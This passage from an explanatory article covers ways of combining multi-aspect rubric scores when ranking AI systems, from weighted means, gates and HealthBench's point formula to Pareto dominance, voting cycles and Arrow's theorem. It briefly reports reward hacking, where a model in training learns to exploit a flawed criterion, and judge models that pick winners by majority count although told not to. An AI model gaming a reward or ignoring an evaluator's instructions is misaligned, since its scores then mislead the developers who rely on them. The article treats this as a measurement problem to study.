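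Under this rule, A needs a correctness weight of about 62 percent to win. If the evaluator had numbered the same five levels from 0 to 4 instead of 1 to 5, A would need 64 percent. At a weight of 63 percent, the winner would depend on how the evaluator numbered the scale.

The minimum takes the lowest score and ignores the others:

score = min(*x*₁, *x*₂, *x*₃)

System A could raise its correctness to 5 and still score 2.8. A checklist that fails an answer for a single "no" works the same way, since it takes the minimum of a list of ones and zeros. The minimum is also sensitive to noise, because the lowest score tends to be one that the raters underestimated. If a system's true score is 4 on all three aspects, and each measured score has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.3, the lowest of the three will average about 3.75. With ten aspects it would average about 3.54, so adding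 aspects lowers the result even when the system is equally good on all of them.

A pass/fail gate rejects any system below a threshold on one aspect and takes the mean of the scores for the rest:

score = mean(*x*₁, *x*₂, *x*₃) if *x*₁ ≥ threshold; otherwise fail

Only A passes a gate that requires a correctness score of 4.5, but if the gate is lowered to 4.0, both systems pass and B wins. A high clarity score can't make up for failing the gate. However, a tiny difference in correctness near the threshold can change which system wins, so scores on the gated aspect need to be precise.

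Lexicographic order compares systems on the most important aspect and moves to the next only if they tie. In machine translation, Kocmi and colleagues cite a 2016 recommendation to judge systems on adequacy and use fluency only to break ties. But averages over hundreds of outputs almost never tie exactly, so the second aspect would rarely affect the ranking.

One fix is to treat small differences as ties, but this can make the ranking circular. Suppose correctness scores within 0.5 points count as equal, and a system C scores 4.3 for correctness and 3.8 for clarity. A ranks above B on correctness. C ties with A on correctness and ranks above it on clarity, and B ranks above C in the same way. Rounding every correctness score to the nearest half point before comparing avoids the circle and ranks C first, A second and B last. However, two nearly equal scores on either side of a rounding boundary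 then count as different.

Error-penalty methods calculate a score from the errors raters mark, instead of from aspect scores. MQM's formula subtracts 5 points for each major error and 1 for each minor error, so a perfect output scores 0 and there is no lower limit. Suppose raters check ten answers from each of two systems and find one major and eight minor errors in A's answers, and three major and two minor errors in B's. A scores −13 and B scores −17. If the penalty for a major error were less than three times the penalty for a minor one, B would score higher. The formula gives no credit for unusual clarity or originality, although a system can offset a major error by making five fewer minor ones.

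With all of these rules except the weighted mean, the result also depends on whether the evaluator combines scores answer by answer or only after averaging each aspect. Suppose a system scores 5 for correctness and 1 for clarity on one answer, then 1 and 5 on the next. It averages 3 on both aspects, so the minimum of its averages is 3. But the minimum for each answer is 1, so the average of those minimums is 1. Taking the minimum for each answer first is better for users who need every answer to be good on both aspects.

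### What a weighted mean assumes

Most benchmarks use some form of weighted mean, which treats the scores as an interval scale, where each step is worth the same. A rubric seldom guarantees that. On correctness, a 5 might mean no errors, a 4 one trivial error and a 3 a serious one. Suppose 60 percent of A's answers got a 5 for correctness and the rest got a 4, while all of B's got a 4. If flawless answers are especially valuable, an evaluator could reasonably number the top level 7 instead of 5. The levels stay in the same order, but A's average for correctness rises from 4.6 to 5.8 and its equally weighted mean rises from 3.60 to 4.00, which puts it ahead of B, still at 3.93.

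The units must also be comparable across aspects. A weight of 60 percent on correctness and 20 percent on clarity means one point of correctness is worth three points of clarity. People who choose weights by asking which aspect matters most may never consider this trade-off. They might agree that correctness matters more than clarity in general, but still prefer a large improvement in clarity to a barely noticeable one in correctness.

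Finally, a weighted mean can't represent interactions between aspects, whatever its weights. An extra point for clarity always adds the same amount, whether or not the answer is true. But clear writing can make a false medical answer more dangerous, because readers are more likely to understand it and act on it. To account for this, an evaluator would have to add a gate, or a term for the combination of clarity and correctness.

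### When spread acts as a weight

Even if these assumptions hold, the weights in the formula may not be the ones that decide the ranking. Suppose A and B belong to a group of ten systems whose scores have standard deviations of 0.2 for correctness, 0.5 for clarity and 0.8 for novelty. If the aspects are uncorrelated and have equal weights, they contribute to the variance of the total in proportion to

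0.2² : 0.5² : 0.8² = 0.04 : 0.25 : 0.64

Novelty then accounts for 69 percent of the variance and correctness for 4 percent, so the evaluator ranks the systems mostly by novelty despite having announced equal weights.

Standardising removes this effect by measuring each score in standard deviations from the group's average:

*z* = (score − average) / standard deviation

A's lead on correctness becomes 0.6/0.2 = 3.0. Its deficits become 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 on clarity and 0.8/0.8 = 1.0 on novelty, which total 2.6, so A now wins with equal weights.

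But the result now depends on the other systems in the group. Suppose new systems with poor correctness join and raise the standard deviation for correctness to 0.4, while those for the other two aspects stay the same. A's lead on correctness falls to 1.5 standard deviations and B overtakes A, although neither system's original scores have changed. Taking the averages and standard deviations from a fixed reference group prevents such reversals.

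Standardising also magnifies noise. If ten systems are equally correct, the small differences in their measured scores are mostly rater error, and standardising makes them as large as real differences in novelty. Correctness should have little influence in that case, because it gives no reason to prefer one system to another.

The choice of aspects also sets weights implicitly. Suppose an evaluator splits clarity into wording and structure, and A scores 3.4 on both while B scores 4.2 on both. Clarity then makes up half of an equally weighted mean instead of a third, and B's lead grows from 0.33 to 0.45.

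*MBABench-2.0 (2026)* tests how well AI agents build financial spreadsheets. Its finance experts wrote 129 criteria and gave each category a fixed share of the score, so adding criteria to a category doesn't increase its weight. For instance, the seven criteria for assumptions share 7 percent of the score. With an eighth, each of the others would count for less, but the category would still count for 7 percent. Individual criteria still vary in weight, from 0.08 percent of the score for saving the file in the right format to 10.36 percent for accurate final calculations.

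### HealthBench and its point system

HealthBench is a prominent example of weights set by experts. As Inspect Evals' *HealthBench*, a public implementation of the test, explains, it has 5,000 conversations and more than 48,000 criteria written by physicians. Each criterion carries between −10 and +10 points, and a judge model decides which ones a reply meets. Then

score = points for all criteria met / sum of the positive points

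In one example, a woman with diabetes who is afraid of needles asks about starting insulin. A reply earns 5 points for explaining why doctors prescribe insulin, 7 for safety monitoring, 6 for addressing her fear and 4 for advising her to consult a professional about doses. It loses 8 for inventing clinical information and 2 for being too technical.

A reply that meets all four positive criteria but also invents clinical information scores (22 − 8)/22, or .64. A reply that invents nothing but covers only the reasons for insulin and the monitoring scores 12/22, or .55. The penalty for fabrication is larger than the reward for any single criterion, but a reply that fabricates can still outscore an honest one by covering more.

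Other medical evaluations handle serious errors differently. *A Multi-Agent LLM Framework for Personalized Health Checkup Interpretation and Guidance (2026)* records critical failures separately so that good scores elsewhere can't offset them. *Patient-specific rubric-based evaluation of large language models across longitudinal cancer care (2026)* gives every criterion for an aspect the same number of points. On some aspects, a reply gets full credit for meeting a criterion, half for partially meeting it, none for an omission and minus half for an error. An error therefore scores lower than an omission, but one fully met criterion still offsets two errors.

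Evaluators also differ in how they handle scores below zero. The pseudocode in *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action (2025)* raises each negative score to zero before averaging, whereas Inspect Evals averages the replies first and limits only the final result. Suppose one reply scores .9 and another, containing harmful advice, scores −.5. Averaging first gives .20. Raising the negative score to zero first gives .45, the same average as if the second reply had been useless but harmless. Comparing two published HealthBench scores therefore requires knowing when each evaluator applied the limit.

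A score also depends on whether a criterion is worded as a reward or a penalty. *OPD Before RL (2026)* gives three criteria for a question about neck pain: 9 points for advice on relieving it, 6 for suggesting less texting, and −5 for failing to say when to seek professional help. With only these criteria, a reply that gives both kinds of advice but doesn't say when to seek help scores (15 − 5)/15, or .67. If the physicians had instead given 5 points for saying when to seek help, the same reply would have scored 15/20, or .75.

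This is one reason *PRBench (2025)*, a benchmark for legal and financial questions, normalizes its scores for separate categories. One way to normalize a score is to rescale it so that the lowest possible total becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. In the neck-pain example, possible totals range from −5 to 15, so the reply's 10 points are 15 points above the bottom of a 20-point range. The normalized score is 15/20, or .75, whichever way the physicians phrase the criterion.

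HealthBench labels its criteria by aspect, but its formula, unlike that of *MBABench-2.0*, doesn't fix each aspect's weight. About 39 percent of the criteria concern completeness, 33 percent accuracy and 8 percent communication. If criteria for each aspect carry similar points on average, communication has roughly a quarter of the influence of accuracy. That ratio partly reflects how many criteria physicians could list for each aspect, which isn't the same as how much the aspect matters to patients.

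Using a few general criteria with fixed weights would be simpler, but the scores might not separate good replies from bad. *RubricRAG* (Dhole, 2026) compared judges that used HealthBench's conversation-specific criteria with judges that used only its five general aspects. Judges with the specific criteria were better at telling a physician's reply from a deliberately poor one. Judges often marked the general criteria as satisfied for both replies, which produced many ties.

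OpenAI released a successor, HealthBench Professional, in 2026. It covers consultations, documentation and medical research. According to OpenMFM's *HealthBench Professional* (2026), three or more physicians reviewed every example. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* reports that the test includes the hardest conversations 3.5 times as often as they would otherwise occur. This oversampling in effect adds another set of weights, applied to conversations instead of aspects.

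GPT-5.4 scored 48.1 on this test, while physicians with unlimited time and web access scored 43.7. The score measures how well replies to deliberately difficult conversations meet a long list of criteria. A short, correct reply can miss many of them, so the physicians' score doesn't mean that they got more than half of the answers wrong. The overall scores don't show where GPT-5.4 gained its lead.

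### Learning the rule from reviewers

Instead of choosing weights, evaluators can estimate them from the scores of raters who gave both aspect scores and an overall score, as in the earlier regression on reviews of research ideas. But any aspect the raters neglected, such as feasibility in those reviews, will also get little weight in the estimates.

A formula that experts write by hand can go wrong in other ways. Noothigattu, Shah and Procaccia (2018), in *Loss Functions, Axioms, and Peer Review*, describe one used at AAAI 2013, a large AI conference. Reviewers scored papers from 1 to 6 on eight criteria, and the organizers told them how to turn those scores into a recommendation. A paper deserved a "strong accept" if it had a 5 or 6 on at least one criterion and no 1s. The organizers wanted to favor exciting but imperfect papers, yet a beautifully written paper that was below average on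 everything else also qualified. Many reviewers ignored the instructions.

Noothigattu and colleagues instead learn a single rule from all the reviews. Like Kitch and Shah's later method, theirs requires only that a higher criterion score never lowers the result. Among all the rules that satisfy this, they choose the one with the smallest total error:

total error = sum over all reviews of |reviewer's recommendation − rule's recommendation|

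They then apply the rule to each review's criterion scores and replace the original recommendation with the result. A reviewer who cares unusually little about novelty can still score a paper as highly novel, but no longer decides how much that score affects the recommendation.

The researchers chose absolute errors because they proved that, within the family of error measures they studied, only the sum of absolute errors has three properties they wanted. They defined these properties for a simplified setting, where everyone reviews every paper and all reviewers agree on its criterion scores. First, if all reviewers make the same recommendation for a paper, the rule should follow it. Second, if one paper's recommendations are at least as good as another's when both sets are sorted from best to worst, the first paper should score at least as high. Third, reviewers shouldn't be able to pull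 the result towards their own view by exaggerating.

In this setting, the rule gives each paper the median recommendation. Suppose three reviewers honestly recommend scores of 4, 5 and 9. The third reviewer can raise the average from 6 to about 6.3 by reporting 10 instead, but the median stays at 5.

The method was applied to 9,197 reviews from IJCAI 2017, another AI conference, which had five criteria. Technical quality and significance had strong, roughly linear effects on the learned recommendation. Writing and relevance mattered only when they were very good or very bad. A weighted mean would therefore describe some criteria well but misrepresent others.

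The papers the rule would have selected had a 79.2 percent overlap with those the conference accepted, so about one accepted paper in five would have been different. Noothigattu and colleagues believe their selection was better because it reflected the whole community's priorities, but they had no independent measure of the papers' quality to test this. The conference's decisions may also have drawn on discussions that the scores didn't capture.

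The size of a fitted rule's error also shows how much reviewers differ in combining the same criteria. *Peer Reviews of Peer Reviews (2023)* fitted one rule to people's evaluations of reviews and missed their overall scores by an average of 0.46 points. Fitting a separate rule for each type of evaluator did no better, with an average error of 0.465. The differences in that study were therefore probably between individuals, or noise.

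### A separate model for each rater

*LLM-Rubric* (Hashemi, Eisner and colleagues, 2025) kept the differences between individual annotators instead of averaging them out. Its 24 annotators rated conversations with IT-help assistants on eight questions about aspects such as naturalness, conciseness and citations, then rated overall user satisfaction from 1 to 4. GPT-3.5, now a very old model, answered the same nine questions in separate calls, and the researchers recorded the probability it gave to each possible answer.

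A small neural network then used all these probabilities to predict each annotator's ratings. Some of its parameters were shared and others were specific to each annotator, so it could learn, for example, that one person cares a lot about citations and another rarely gives a 4.

The researchers trained the network on ratings of 250 artificial conversations and tested it on 223 real ones. The table shows the typical (root-mean-square) error in predicting overall satisfaction:

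| Prediction | Error |
|---|---|
| GPT-3.5's own overall score | 0.90 |
| The average rating from the artificial conversations, every time | 0.82 |
| LLM-Rubric without annotator-specific parameters | 0.60 |
| LLM-Rubric | 0.42 |

GPT-3.5's overall score was thus less accurate than a constant guess, but its answers to all nine questions became useful once the network had learned how each annotator rated. Dropping the question about redundancy barely changed the error, while dropping the one about whether citations were present raised it to 0.57.

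The true size of the improvement is uncertain, however, because two of the study's measures conflict. On the artificial conversations, a constant guess again had an error of 0.82, so the ratings had a standard deviation of about that size. LLM-Rubric's predictions had a correlation of .40 with the ratings. The smallest error compatible with that correlation is

0.82 × √(1 − .40²) ≈ 0.75

but the researchers report 0.40. They may have calculated the correlation in some other way, such as separately for each annotator. If so, much of the improvement could come from learning how generous each annotator is, which wouldn't help to rank systems.

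The researchers also gave the network the annotators' own answers to the eight questions. On the real conversations, the correlation with overall satisfaction rose to .72, or .58 without annotator-specific parameters. Even a person's complete profile left about half of the variation in that person's overall scores unexplained. Some of that unexplained variation is surely noise, but some may come from qualities that the eight questions missed.

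A separate model suits an assistant that serves one person. A public leaderboard still has to combine the predictions for different people. Each new rater must also score enough outputs for the network to learn their habits. The annotators in this study rated an average of 31 artificial conversations each.

### Rubric scores as training rewards

Developers also use these combined scores to train models. In reinforcement learning, a model tries several answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. A multi-aspect reward model predicts a score for each aspect of an answer, and a rule combines these scores into one reward. Hashemi and colleagues suggest keeping the scores separate during training and using each user's weights to combine them when the model answers, but they did not test this.

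A reward's stated weight can also differ from its actual influence. Dhole trained a model to write rubrics using a reward that gave similarity to human-written rubrics a weight of 5, variety a weight of 2 and correct formatting a weight of 1, along with a fourth term. Once nearly every attempt is formatted correctly, the formatting reward no longer separates good attempts from bad ones, whatever its weight.

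Training also makes the weaknesses of an aggregation rule more serious. A finished system may happen to benefit from a badly designed criterion, but a model in training can learn to exploit it in every answer. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse (2026)* deals with this problem, known as reward hacking, in rubric-based training.

*Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (Lv, Chen and colleagues, 2026) focuses on interactions between criteria. If a rubric rewards both accurate facts and good use of evidence, a weighted sum gives an answer credit for using evidence even when the facts are wrong. Penalties can go wrong in the same way, as when a reply that contains no medical advice loses points for omitting a medical disclaimer.

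Their method, GEAR, uses a map of which criteria depend on others. It treats the judge's scores as probabilities and reduces the credit for a criterion when its prerequisite probably isn't met. Take an answer with a .9 probability of using evidence well but only a .2 probability of having accurate facts. If accuracy is a strong prerequisite, GEAR keeps 20 percent of the credit for evidence when accuracy fails, so the adjusted probability is

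.9 × (.2 + .8 × .2) ≈ .32

A weighted sum would use the full .9. A strict gate would use 0 if it counted the facts as wrong.

Lv and colleagues trained two small models with each rule and tested them on medical, writing and legal benchmarks. These are the average scores:

| Model | Weighted sum | Strict gate | GEAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 66.4 | 64.0 | 72.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66.6 | 64.1 | 73.9 |

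The strict gate did worse than the weighted sum on all three benchmarks for both models. The researchers argue that strict gates are fragile when judges are noisy, because one wrong verdict on a prerequisite removes all the credit that depends on it. This is a good reason to avoid strict gates in training, which rewards each answer separately. It is a weaker reason to avoid them when ranking finished systems, because an evaluator can average a system's correctness over hundreds of answers before applying a gate.

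### Reporting a range of weights

If reasonable people would choose different weights, evaluators can show how the result changes with them. *A Multi-Agent LLM Framework for Personalized Health Checkup Interpretation and Guidance* did a simple version of this. Its rubric has seven parts scored from 0 to 2, and numerical accuracy and medical safety count 1.25 times as much as the others. According to the main judge, the two systems differed by 0.103 points with these weights and by 0.109 with equal weights.

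That agreement is weak evidence that the result is robust, because the two sets of weights were nearly the same. Numerical accuracy and safety each had about 17 percent of the weight in the original scheme and 14 percent in the equal one. Doubling or tripling their weight would have been a stronger test.

For A and B, reporting where the winner changes is more informative. B wins unless correctness gets more than 57 percent of the weight. Because A trails by the same 0.8 points on clarity and novelty, this threshold stays the same however the evaluator divides the remaining weight between them. B wins in about 82 percent of all combinations of weights, but that percentage treats every combination as equally reasonable, which few users would. A is the better choice for a hospital that would never give correctness less than 70 percent of the weight, and B for a magazine that would never give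 it more than 40 percent.

The report should also allow for errors in the scores. If each of the six averages has a standard error of 0.1 and the errors are independent, B is clearly ahead when correctness has less than about 45 percent of the weight, and A is clearly ahead above about 72 percent. Between those weights, the difference could be due to chance, and choosing between A and B would require more ratings.

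## Can profiles rank systems against each other?

Most of the rules in the last section depend on how much weight each aspect gets, but profiles can sometimes rank systems without weights. If one system is better than another on at least one aspect and worse on none, it Pareto-dominates the other and has a higher weighted mean for any set of positive weights.

Dominance can't form a cycle, because if A dominates B and B dominates C, A also dominates C. But it usually leaves some pairs of systems unordered, so it gives a partial order instead of a full ranking. The systems in an unordered pair are incomparable, not tied, because the choice between them depends on what the user cares about, whereas a user could pick either of two tied systems.

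Popov and colleagues report accuracy and fluency scores for eight sets of English–Russian translations. In 20 of the 28 possible pairs, one set dominates the other on these two scores. Nothing dominates Dubformer or the human translation, so they form the top tier. Without those two, nothing dominates Claude 3.5, Unbabel or Yandex, which form the second tier. GPT-4 and Online-G form the third, and Llama is last. These four tiers are not a ranking, because two sets in different tiers can be incomparable. For example, the human translation is a tier above Claude 3.5, but Claude 3.5 scores higher on accuracy, so neither dominates the other.

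### How many pairs can dominance order?

Suppose the aspects are unrelated and there are no ties. A then has an even chance of leading B on each of *k* aspects, and it leads on all of them with probability (1/2)^*k*. B has the same chance, so

probability that two systems are comparable = 2 × (1/2)^*k* = 2^(1 − *k*)

Positive correlation makes dominance more common. If scores are normally distributed and every pair of aspects correlates at .5, the probability that one system leads on every aspect is 2/(*k* + 1). This is because A's lead on each aspect behaves like a separate random number minus one random number shared by all aspects. A leads everywhere only if the shared number is the smallest of all *k* + 1, which has a probability of 1/(*k* + 1). B leads everywhere only if the shared number is the largest, which has the same probability.

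| Aspects | Comparable pairs, unrelated aspects | Comparable pairs, correlation of .5 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 67% |
| 3 | 25% | 50% |
| 5 | 6.3% | 33% |
| 10 | 0.2% | 18% |

If aspect scores were perfectly correlated, profiles could rank every pair of systems, but any single aspect would give the same ranking. Profiles therefore rank systems most easily when they add least to a single score. The problem is worse when the correlation comes from a halo effect, since one system can then seem better on every aspect only because raters liked it more overall.

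Adding an aspect can make two comparable systems incomparable, but not the reverse. A developer whose system trails on every aspect can keep it from being dominated by persuading the evaluator to add one on which it leads.

### Dominance in human judgements

*Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026) describes HUMAINE, a project that compared 28 models. Each of 23,404 people in the United States and Britain chatted with two anonymous models at once. They then picked the better model, or a tie, on task performance, communication style, fluidity of the interaction, and trust and safety, and finally picked an overall winner.

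In *When Rubrics Do Not Decide*, Pan, Xia and colleagues (2026) checked how often one model dominated the other in a later release of 30,425 HUMAINE comparisons. One model dominated in 78.0 percent of them, far above the 12.5 percent expected if the four aspects were unrelated and there were no ties. Ties account for much of the difference, because a model can tie on some aspects and still dominate. All four aspects favored the same model in only 17.3 percent of comparisons.

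Some of those ties may hide real differences. Petrova and colleagues found that participants called a tie 65 percent of the time on trust and safety, compared with 10 percent of the time when choosing an overall winner. They suggest that ordinary conversations rarely test a model's safety. A model could therefore dominate another on all four aspects even though nobody had really tested trust and safety.

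When one model dominated and the participant named an overall winner, they chose a different model only 0.9 percent of the time. That is reassuring, but the same person made all five judgements in one sitting, so a halo effect may have made them more consistent.

Pan and colleagues tested dominance on helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness in MultiPref, a dataset in which four raters compare each pair of answers. Dominance based on a rater's own aspect judgements contradicted that rater's overall choice in 0.6 percent of 2,707 comparisons. Dominance based on the average of the other three raters' judgements contradicted it in 28.8 percent of the same comparisons. Dominance doesn't require weighting the aspects, but people can still disagree about which answer is better on each one.

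These figures concern single conversations or answers, but Petrova and colleagues also ranked the 28 models on each aspect. Gemini 2.5 Pro came first on all four, so it dominated the rest. (In their discussion section, they instead name a DeepSeek model as the leader on communication style, which would mean that neither of those two models dominated the other.) Lower down, the order depended on the aspect. Grok 3 was second on task performance and eighth on fluidity, while Mistral's Magistral Medium was seventh on task performance and second on fluidity, so neither dominated the other.

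### Judge models that pick a winner anyway

A judge model may name a winner even when the rubric doesn't determine one. Pan and colleagues gave six open-weight models lists showing which of two responses was better on each of five criteria. They told the models to name a winner only if one response dominated the other, and not to count how many criteria each response won.

The models were right every time one response dominated. But when the criteria conflicted, they named a winner in 9 to 81 percent of 1,345 cases, depending on the model. A model chose the same response 577 times after the researchers swapped the order of the two, and each time it chose the one that won on more criteria, even though deciding by majority count was forbidden.

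Reasoning helped a lot. Three models with reasoning switched on broke the rule only twice in 9,720 judgements. But reasoning can't make up for a rubric that doesn't specify how to trade one criterion against another. When GPT-6.1-sol read the responses themselves, with no rule for resolving conflicts, it named a winner in 176 of 400 presentations where the criteria conflicted. In 119 of those, it didn't state the trade-off it relied on. Checking for dominance takes a few lines of code, so evaluators can ask the judge for aspect scores and compare them with a program.

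### A majority vote that goes in a circle

To order more pairs, an evaluator could rank one system above another when it does better on a majority of aspects. If there are no ties, this is the same as dominance when there are two aspects, because a majority of two is both. With three aspects, every pair has a winner. System B from the last section, which led on clarity and novelty, would beat System A by two aspects to one.

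Picking whichever model won more of the four aspects worked fairly well on single HUMAINE comparisons. It decided 87.8 percent of them and contradicted the participant's overall choice 1.9 percent of the time. But most of those comparisons were easy because one model dominated. Where the aspects conflicted, the overall choice went against the majority about 11 percent of the time.

Majority voting has a worse problem when there are three or more systems. Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Arrow*, found this example in published results from HELM, a framework that records several metrics for each model. The models, now long outdated, answered the formal logic questions in MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. Higher accuracy, shorter times and shorter outputs are better.

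| | Accuracy | Time (seconds) | Length (bytes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.65 | 0.49 | 1.17 |
| Qwen1.5 | 0.49 | 0.32 | 2.00 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.40 | 0.41 | 1.00 |

GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5 on accuracy and length, Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5 on accuracy and time, and GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4 on time and length. If each aspect counts as one vote, every model beats one rival and loses to the other, so no ranking agrees with all three results. The French mathematician Condorcet described such cycles in elections in 1785.

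### Arrow's theorem

A different voting rule would avoid the cycle, but it would have some other defect. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that no rule for combining rankings can meet all of these conditions when there are at least three systems and two aspects:

- **Any input.** The rule works for every possible combination of aspect rankings.
- **A full ranking.** It puts all the systems in order, possibly with ties, and never produces a cycle.
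- **Unanimity.** If every aspect ranks A above B, so does the overall ranking.
- **Independence.** The overall order of A and B depends only on how each aspect orders A and B, not on where other systems come.
- **No dictator.** No single aspect always gets its way regardless of the others.

The formal logic results also show why the theorem holds. Call a group of metrics decisive if the overall ranking must follow whenever all its members agree. Suppose accuracy and time are decisive together. Both put Qwen1.5 above GPT-3.5, so the overall ranking must do the same. That leaves GPT-4:

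- If GPT-4 goes above GPT-3.5, accuracy has overruled time and length, which both favor GPT-3.5.
- If it doesn't, it must be below Qwen1.5, and time has overruled accuracy and length, which both favor GPT-4.

Either way, the overall ranking of one pair of models follows one metric against the other two. By independence, this holds for that pair wherever the metrics place the third model. A further step, which brings in other models, extends the result to every pair, so that metric is a dictator. With more metrics, we start from the whole group, which is decisive by unanimity, and keep splitting it in this way until one metric is left.

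Each way of ranking systems gives up a different condition:

| Method | What it gives up |
|---|---|
| Pareto dominance | A full ranking, because some pairs stay unordered |
| Majority vote on each pair | A full ranking, because cycles can occur |
| Average rank across aspects | Independence |
| Ranking by correctness, with other aspects only breaking ties | No dictator |
| Weighted mean of scores | Independence in Arrow's sense, because the sizes of the gaps matter |

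The theorem does not apply to the weighted mean because the mean uses more than rankings. However, the mean assumes that points on different aspects are comparable, and this assumption must be justified. *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks* (Zhang and Hardt, 2024), which restates the theorem with benchmark tasks as the voters, points out that the assumption can fail even when the scales look alike, because points may be easier to gain on one task than on another.

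The theorem also requires a rule to work for every possible combination of rankings, which a real benchmark may not need. If the aspects' rankings always follow certain patterns, majority voting can meet all the other conditions.

### How common are cycles?

Gordienko and colleagues found at least one cycle in 51 of the 57 MMLU subjects. This is unsurprising, because they looked for any cycle among all sets of three models and all sets of three metrics from a list of six. With 22 models, there are up to 30,800 such combinations per subject, and purely random rankings would produce a cycle in about one combination in 18.

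A better guide is how often majority voting produces a full ranking for a particular choice of models and metrics. The researchers tested 83 sets of models with 42 sets of metrics, which gives 3,486 settings, on all 57 subjects. Voting produced a full ranking in 93.7 percent of cases, compared with 66.6 percent for random rankings. It failed more often as the number of models grew. With three metrics, it succeeded 98 percent of the time for three models and 80 percent for nine.

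The metrics mattered even more. Four of the six metrics in this experiment were versions of accuracy that differ mainly in how strictly they match an answer's format. The other two were time and length. For sets of three metrics, the results were:

| Metrics | Single-peaked | Group-separable | Full ranking by majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three for accuracy | 99.98% | 99.77% | 100.00% |
| Two for accuracy, one for efficiency | 82.39% | 88.33% | 99.94% |
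| One for accuracy, two for efficiency | 39.79% | 53.61% | 80.84% |

The middle row is weaker than it looks because two nearly identical accuracy metrics will usually outweigh the efficiency metric, so the ranking mostly reflects accuracy. Splitting an aspect in two increases its influence here, just as it does in a weighted mean.

### Three patterns that prevent cycles

The table's second and third columns refer to patterns that guarantee a full ranking when the number of metrics is odd. Rankings are single-peaked if we can arrange the models along a line so that every metric ranks one model highest and, on either side of it, ranks models lower the further away they are. The line might run from left to right in politics, or from small and fast to large and accurate for language models.

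With three models, this simply means that at least one of them is never last. In the formal logic results, GPT-3.5 is last on accuracy, GPT-4 on time and Qwen1.5 on length, so no arrangement works. On MMLU's questions about human aging, two versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 ranked as follows:

| Metric | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | GPT-4, later version | GPT-4, earlier version | GPT-3.5 |
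| Time | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4, earlier version | GPT-4, later version |
| Length | GPT-4, earlier version | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4, later version |

Each metric ranks a different system first, but the earlier GPT-4 is never last, so it can go in the middle when the systems are placed on a line. It beats each of the other two systems on two of the three metrics, and GPT-3.5 comes second.

Rankings are group-separable if we can split the models into two groups so that every metric ranks one group entirely above the other, and can keep splitting each group in the same way. This can happen when some models are clearly weaker than the rest on everything. The third pattern, distance-restrictedness, allows any two metrics to disagree about at most one pair of models. It prevents cycles whether the number of metrics is odd or even, although pairs can tie when the number is even.

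In 1,426 of the 3,486 settings (41 percent), rankings were single-peaked on all 57 subjects. The share was 99 percent when all the metrics measured accuracy and 33 percent when at least one measured efficiency. So, as with dominance, the guarantee is most likely to hold when the metrics measure much the same thing.

### Would rubric aspects conflict as much?

Speed and length may conflict with accuracy more than most aspects do. A larger model is often both more accurate and slower, whereas someone who writes a correct answer will often write a clear one too. Rubric aspects such as correctness and clarity might therefore produce fewer cycles. Some rubric aspects still conflict, such as completeness and conciseness, which were negatively related in GPT-4o's judgements on Arena-Hard.

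Gordienko and colleagues also tested classifiers, older machine-learning programs that sort data into categories. In the PMLB collection, the three metrics are accuracy and two kinds of robustness to data errors, all of which measure quality. In OpenML, two of the three metrics are computing times.

| Benchmark | At least one pattern holds | Full ranking by majority | One system beats all others |
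|---|---|---|---|
| HELM MMLU: accuracy, time, length | 65% | 81% | 84% |
| PMLB: accuracy, two kinds of robustness | 27% | 81% | 95% |
| OpenML: accuracy, two computing times | 5% | 50% | 76% |

The comparison of PMLB and OpenML supports the idea that quality metrics conflict less, though the two contain different datasets and OpenML has seven classifiers to PMLB's six. The three patterns are also stricter than necessary, since most PMLB datasets had none of them but still gave a full ranking.

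There is little direct evidence from language-model rubrics. *Measurement Risk in Supervised Financial NLP* (2026) found no cycles among four models tested on 253 items from one financial dataset. When the researchers used only the metrics they considered sound, three ways of combining them also gave the same ranking. With so few models, though, cycles would be fairly uncommon even if the rankings were random. HUMAINE would be a better test because it ranks 28 models on four human-judged aspects. Researchers could avoid tied votes by counting the cycles for each set of three aspects.

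### Average ranks and pairwise votes

The Borda count always gives a ranking. On each aspect, a system earns one point for every system below it, and its total across aspects determines its rank. Many benchmarks instead report the mean win rate, the share of its matchups that a system wins, which produces the same order.

Both methods violate independence, so a new system can change the order of two old ones. Zhang and Hardt give an example with nine tasks, where the systems are here called P, Q, R and S:

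| Tasks | Order before S joins | Order after S joins |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | P, Q, R | P, Q, S, R |
| 3 | Q, R, P | Q, S, R, P |
| 2 | R, P, Q | R, P, Q, S |

Without S, P and Q have ten wins each and R has seven. S loses to Q on all nine tasks but to P on only six, so adding S brings Q to 19 wins and P to 16. This breaks the tie between P and Q, even though their results against each other are unchanged on every task.

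On MMLU's world history questions, Claude 3 Opus was third among 15 models by average rank across accuracy, time and length. Adding a version of Llama 2, which was less accurate than all 15, dropped Claude to fifth. Llama was faster than Claude but slower than GPT-3.5, so it pushed Claude down a place on time without affecting GPT-3.5, which overtook Claude. In 44 of MMLU's 57 subjects, Gordienko and colleagues found at least one model whose addition changed the order of at least one pair of other models.

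Condorcet methods compare each pair of systems by majority vote and put a system first if it beats every other. They differ when no such system exists. Copeland's rule ranks systems by the number of rivals they beat minus the number that beat them. Minimax ranks systems by their heaviest defeat, with the smallest first.

Rofin, Mikhailov and colleagues (2022), in *Vote'n'Rank*, compared these rules on GLUE, an older language benchmark with 30 systems. They started with two random systems, added the rest one at a time, and counted how often an added system changed the order of the first two. The table gives the average count over 50 runs and the number of ties in the full ranking.

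| Rule | Changes of order | Tied systems |
|---|---|---|
| Mean score | 0 | 1 |
| Copeland | 2.8 | 6 |
| Minimax | 2.9 | 21 |
| Plurality (most first places) | 5.3 | 25 |
| Borda | 8.0 | 0 |

Copeland's rule looks like the best compromise among these voting rules because it was much more stable than Borda and produced far fewer ties than minimax. But all these rules ignore how large a system's lead is on each metric, so a system that is slightly clearer and slightly more novel will beat one that is far more correct. Gordienko and colleagues suggest giving an important metric extra votes, but that brings back the problem of choosing weights.

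### Diversity against stability

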